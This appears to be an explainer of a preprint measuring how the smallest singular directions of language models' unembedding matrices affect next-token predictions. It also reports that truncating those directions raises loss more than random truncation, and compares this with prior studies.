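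A direction can therefore have a small singular value and still matter for the choice between likely tokens. Take a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and two perpendicular directions. Along the first, half the token vectors have a component of 0.1 and the other half −0.1, with "cup" and "glass" both at 0.1. Along the second, "cup" has 1, "glass" has −1 and every other token has 0. The singular values are 10 and about 1.4, respectively. Moving the state by half a unit along the first direction gives a logit distance of 25 but doesn't change the odds between "cup" and "glass". The same move along the second gives a logit distance of only 0.5 but shifts those odds from even to 73 against 27.

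For small moves along a single direction, the ratio between K and D depends only on which tokens differ along that direction. The singular value cancels out of the ratio, so its small size doesn't cause the large effect. We have to measure a real model to find out whether likely tokens differ in its bottom band, because the mathematics doesn't require them to.

### Ten models

Xu tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and the base versions of Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. Xu ran each model on 128-token pieces of web text. For 1,024 of these pieces, Xu replaced the bottom-band component of the final state at the last token with the average of that component over 512 other texts. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with the same number of directions and rescaled each random change to the length of the bottom-band change.

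In all ten models, the bottom-band change moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average it changed the prediction and raised the loss several times as much. In the two Qwen models, it changed the prediction 3.5 and 4.1 times as much as the random changes did. Their bottom bands include two or three directions with singular values close to zero. These directions make up about 40% of the change's squared length but have almost no effect. When Xu left them out, the ratios rose to 7.7 and 8.5.

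For most of the twenty bands, the prediction change per unit of logit distance is within a factor of about two of the random value. It rises steeply over the last few bands, reaching 12 to 38 times the random value in the bottom one. The top band still matters more in total because it moves the logits much further. In nine of the ten models, removing the top band's content raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band's.

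Entropy neurons can't account for these results, because the normalization scale was held fixed. Xu also tested 56 further combinations of model, text and position, including program code, earlier positions in the text and two instruction-tuned models. Letting the normalization work as usual in these tests increased the bottom band's prediction change, relative to random changes, by at most 21%. The pattern at equal length held in all but one of the 56, Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code.

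The effect varies widely between texts, which the averages don't show. In 83–93% of texts, depending on the model, the bottom-band change has an unusually large effect on the prediction relative to how far it moves the logits. But it moves the logits less than random changes do, so its total effect on the prediction is larger than theirs in only 47–68% of texts. In the median text, it raises the loss at most slightly more than random changes do. The 10% of texts with the most extra loss compared with random changes account for 63–115% of the total extra loss. A figure above 100% means that the remaining texts together had slightly lower loss than under random changes.

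### The two leading candidates

If likely tokens differ mainly in the bottom band, the difference between the vectors of the top two tokens, w₁ − w₂, should have much of its length there. Xu measured the share of its squared length in the bottom band, which would be 5% for a random vector. The share was 18–28% at the 8th and 32nd tokens of web text, and below 5% for two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

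Much of this comes from token frequency. When Xu drew pairs in proportion to how often the model predicts each token, their share was already 7 to 11 times that of a random pair. The share for the two leading candidates was another 29–59% higher. Common tokens in general therefore differ from one another in the bottom band, and the candidates for a particular text differ there somewhat more.

The way token vectors form may help explain this. Most tokens in the vocabulary are rare, and training pushes their vectors in similar directions. Every token counts equally toward the singular values, so these mostly reflect how the vectors of rare tokens vary, while a few common tokens receive most of the probability. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest singular directions strongly affect the logits of common tokens, which fits this explanation, although neither study tests it.

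The share also predicts which texts are vulnerable. When Xu grouped the texts by their share, the extra loss was near zero or negative in groups with an average share below 5%, and rose only in groups above that level. Within each model, texts with a larger share also had a larger prediction change relative to random (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.82).

The cup-and-glass example covers only part of the effect. Xu divided the excess prediction change into three parts. Probability shifts between the two leading candidates accounted for 27–51% of the excess, shifts between that pair and all other tokens for 44–64%, and changes among those other tokens for the remaining 1–15%. In most models, shifts between the pair and the other tokens accounted for more of the excess than shifts within the pair.

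Replacing the band with an average might damage the state without showing what the band contributes, so Xu also exchanged bottom-band components between texts. The donor text's top prediction was the recipient's second-ranked prediction. In nine models, the exchange closed a median of 15–54% of the gap between the two texts' log-odds for the recipient's top two candidates, beyond what random replacements of equal length achieved. The result for Qwen3-8B was 13%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Random donors produced no such transfer, probably because they gave almost no probability to either candidate.

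Raising the softmax temperature tests the explanation more directly, because dividing the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 evens out the probabilities. The weights p_s p_t then become more equal, and the prediction change becomes more like the logit distance. At T = 0.5, the bottom band's prediction change was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of random changes. At T = 8, it was 0.09 to 0.30 times that of random changes, almost exactly the ratio for the logit distance. The large effect therefore depends on a concentrated prediction.

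Xu suggests that training may produce this effect. In simplified linear models, the part of the weights that separates possible next tokens from impossible ones keeps growing, while the part that sets the odds among the possible ones settles at a finite size. In a real unembedding, the first part might correspond to large singular values and the second to small ones. The measurements fit the proposed link between small singular values and the odds among possible tokens, since the bottom band shifts probability within the leading pair more than the top band does, relative to random changes. They do not establish that large singular values separate possible tokens from impossible ones.

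### Truncating the unembedding

Compression methods often save memory by approximating a matrix with one of lower rank. The standard approach drops the directions with the smallest singular values, which minimizes the squared error in the matrix entries. Xu tried this on the unembedding, removing 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions without retraining the models. Xu also added a fixed correction to keep the average contribution of the removed directions.

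At every size and in every model, dropping the smallest singular values raised the loss more than dropping random directions. At 20%, the difference ranged from 0.11 to 1.24 nats. In almost every model, dropping the smallest singular values also changed the logits less, so someone who checked only the error in the logits would have chosen the method that raised the loss more.

Xu then ranked the same singular directions by how much removing each would change the prediction, as estimated from the 512 texts set aside earlier. At 20%, dropping the lowest-ranked directions raised the loss 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random truncation did. The directions selected under the two rankings overlapped by at most 27%.

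A third method, which used no information about token probabilities, did better still in most models. It minimizes the error in the logits on real states, so it accounts for how much the states vary along each direction. At 20%, about half of what it removed (47–63%) lay in the four bands with the smallest singular values. Much of the bottom of the spectrum is therefore safe to remove if one chooses the right parts, and measuring error in the logits isn't always misleading. Ranking by singular value goes wrong because it accounts for neither which directions the states vary along nor which tokens are likely.

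Xu argues that the same mistake could affect both interpretability work that ranks a model's components by how much they change the logits and editing methods that assume a small change to the state is safe, but does not test either claim in the preprint.

### Studies that found little effect

Two earlier studies suggest that removing these directions has little effect. Xu reports that Hu and colleagues (2026) removed the bottom 5% of directions in HARP, a method for detecting hallucinations, and found that the tokens a model generates by always taking its top choice still ranked high. Joshi and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest 5–15% of singular values and found task accuracy largely unchanged.

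These findings are partly compatible with Xu's. Accuracy falls only when an answer changes from right to wrong, and the probability of the right answer can fall a good deal before that happens. Most of the extra loss in Xu's experiments also comes from a minority of texts, so a test made up of easier predictions could miss it.

However, Xu also measured top tokens and got a different result. In Llama 3.1 8B, which the HARP study also used, HARP's removal left the original top token in first place in only 47% of texts, compared with 68% for random removals of equal length. HARP's evaluation used different prompts and a different scoring method, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the removal clearly doesn't preserve rankings in general.

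In the Qwen models, whether HARP's removal does more damage than a random one depends on the measure. The bottom band makes up so much of their states that removing it, or an equally long random part, changes most predictions. The original top token stayed first in 15–16% of texts after HARP's removal and in 5–13% after the random ones. HARP's removal looks milder by this count, which ignores how far the token falls in the other texts. But the token's median rank fell to 3,434 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37,732 in Qwen3-8B after HARP's removal, compared with 57 and 1,110 after the random ones.

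Xu's tests don't show how much the bottom band matters for the tasks that Joshi and colleagues used. The tests cover only single next-token predictions in web text and code, at most 128 tokens into a text. Even the instruction-tuned models received plain text without chat formatting. Replacing part of a state with an average or a random vector may create states that no text produces. The ten models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the tests also don't show whether the leading candidates of much larger models differ in the same directions.
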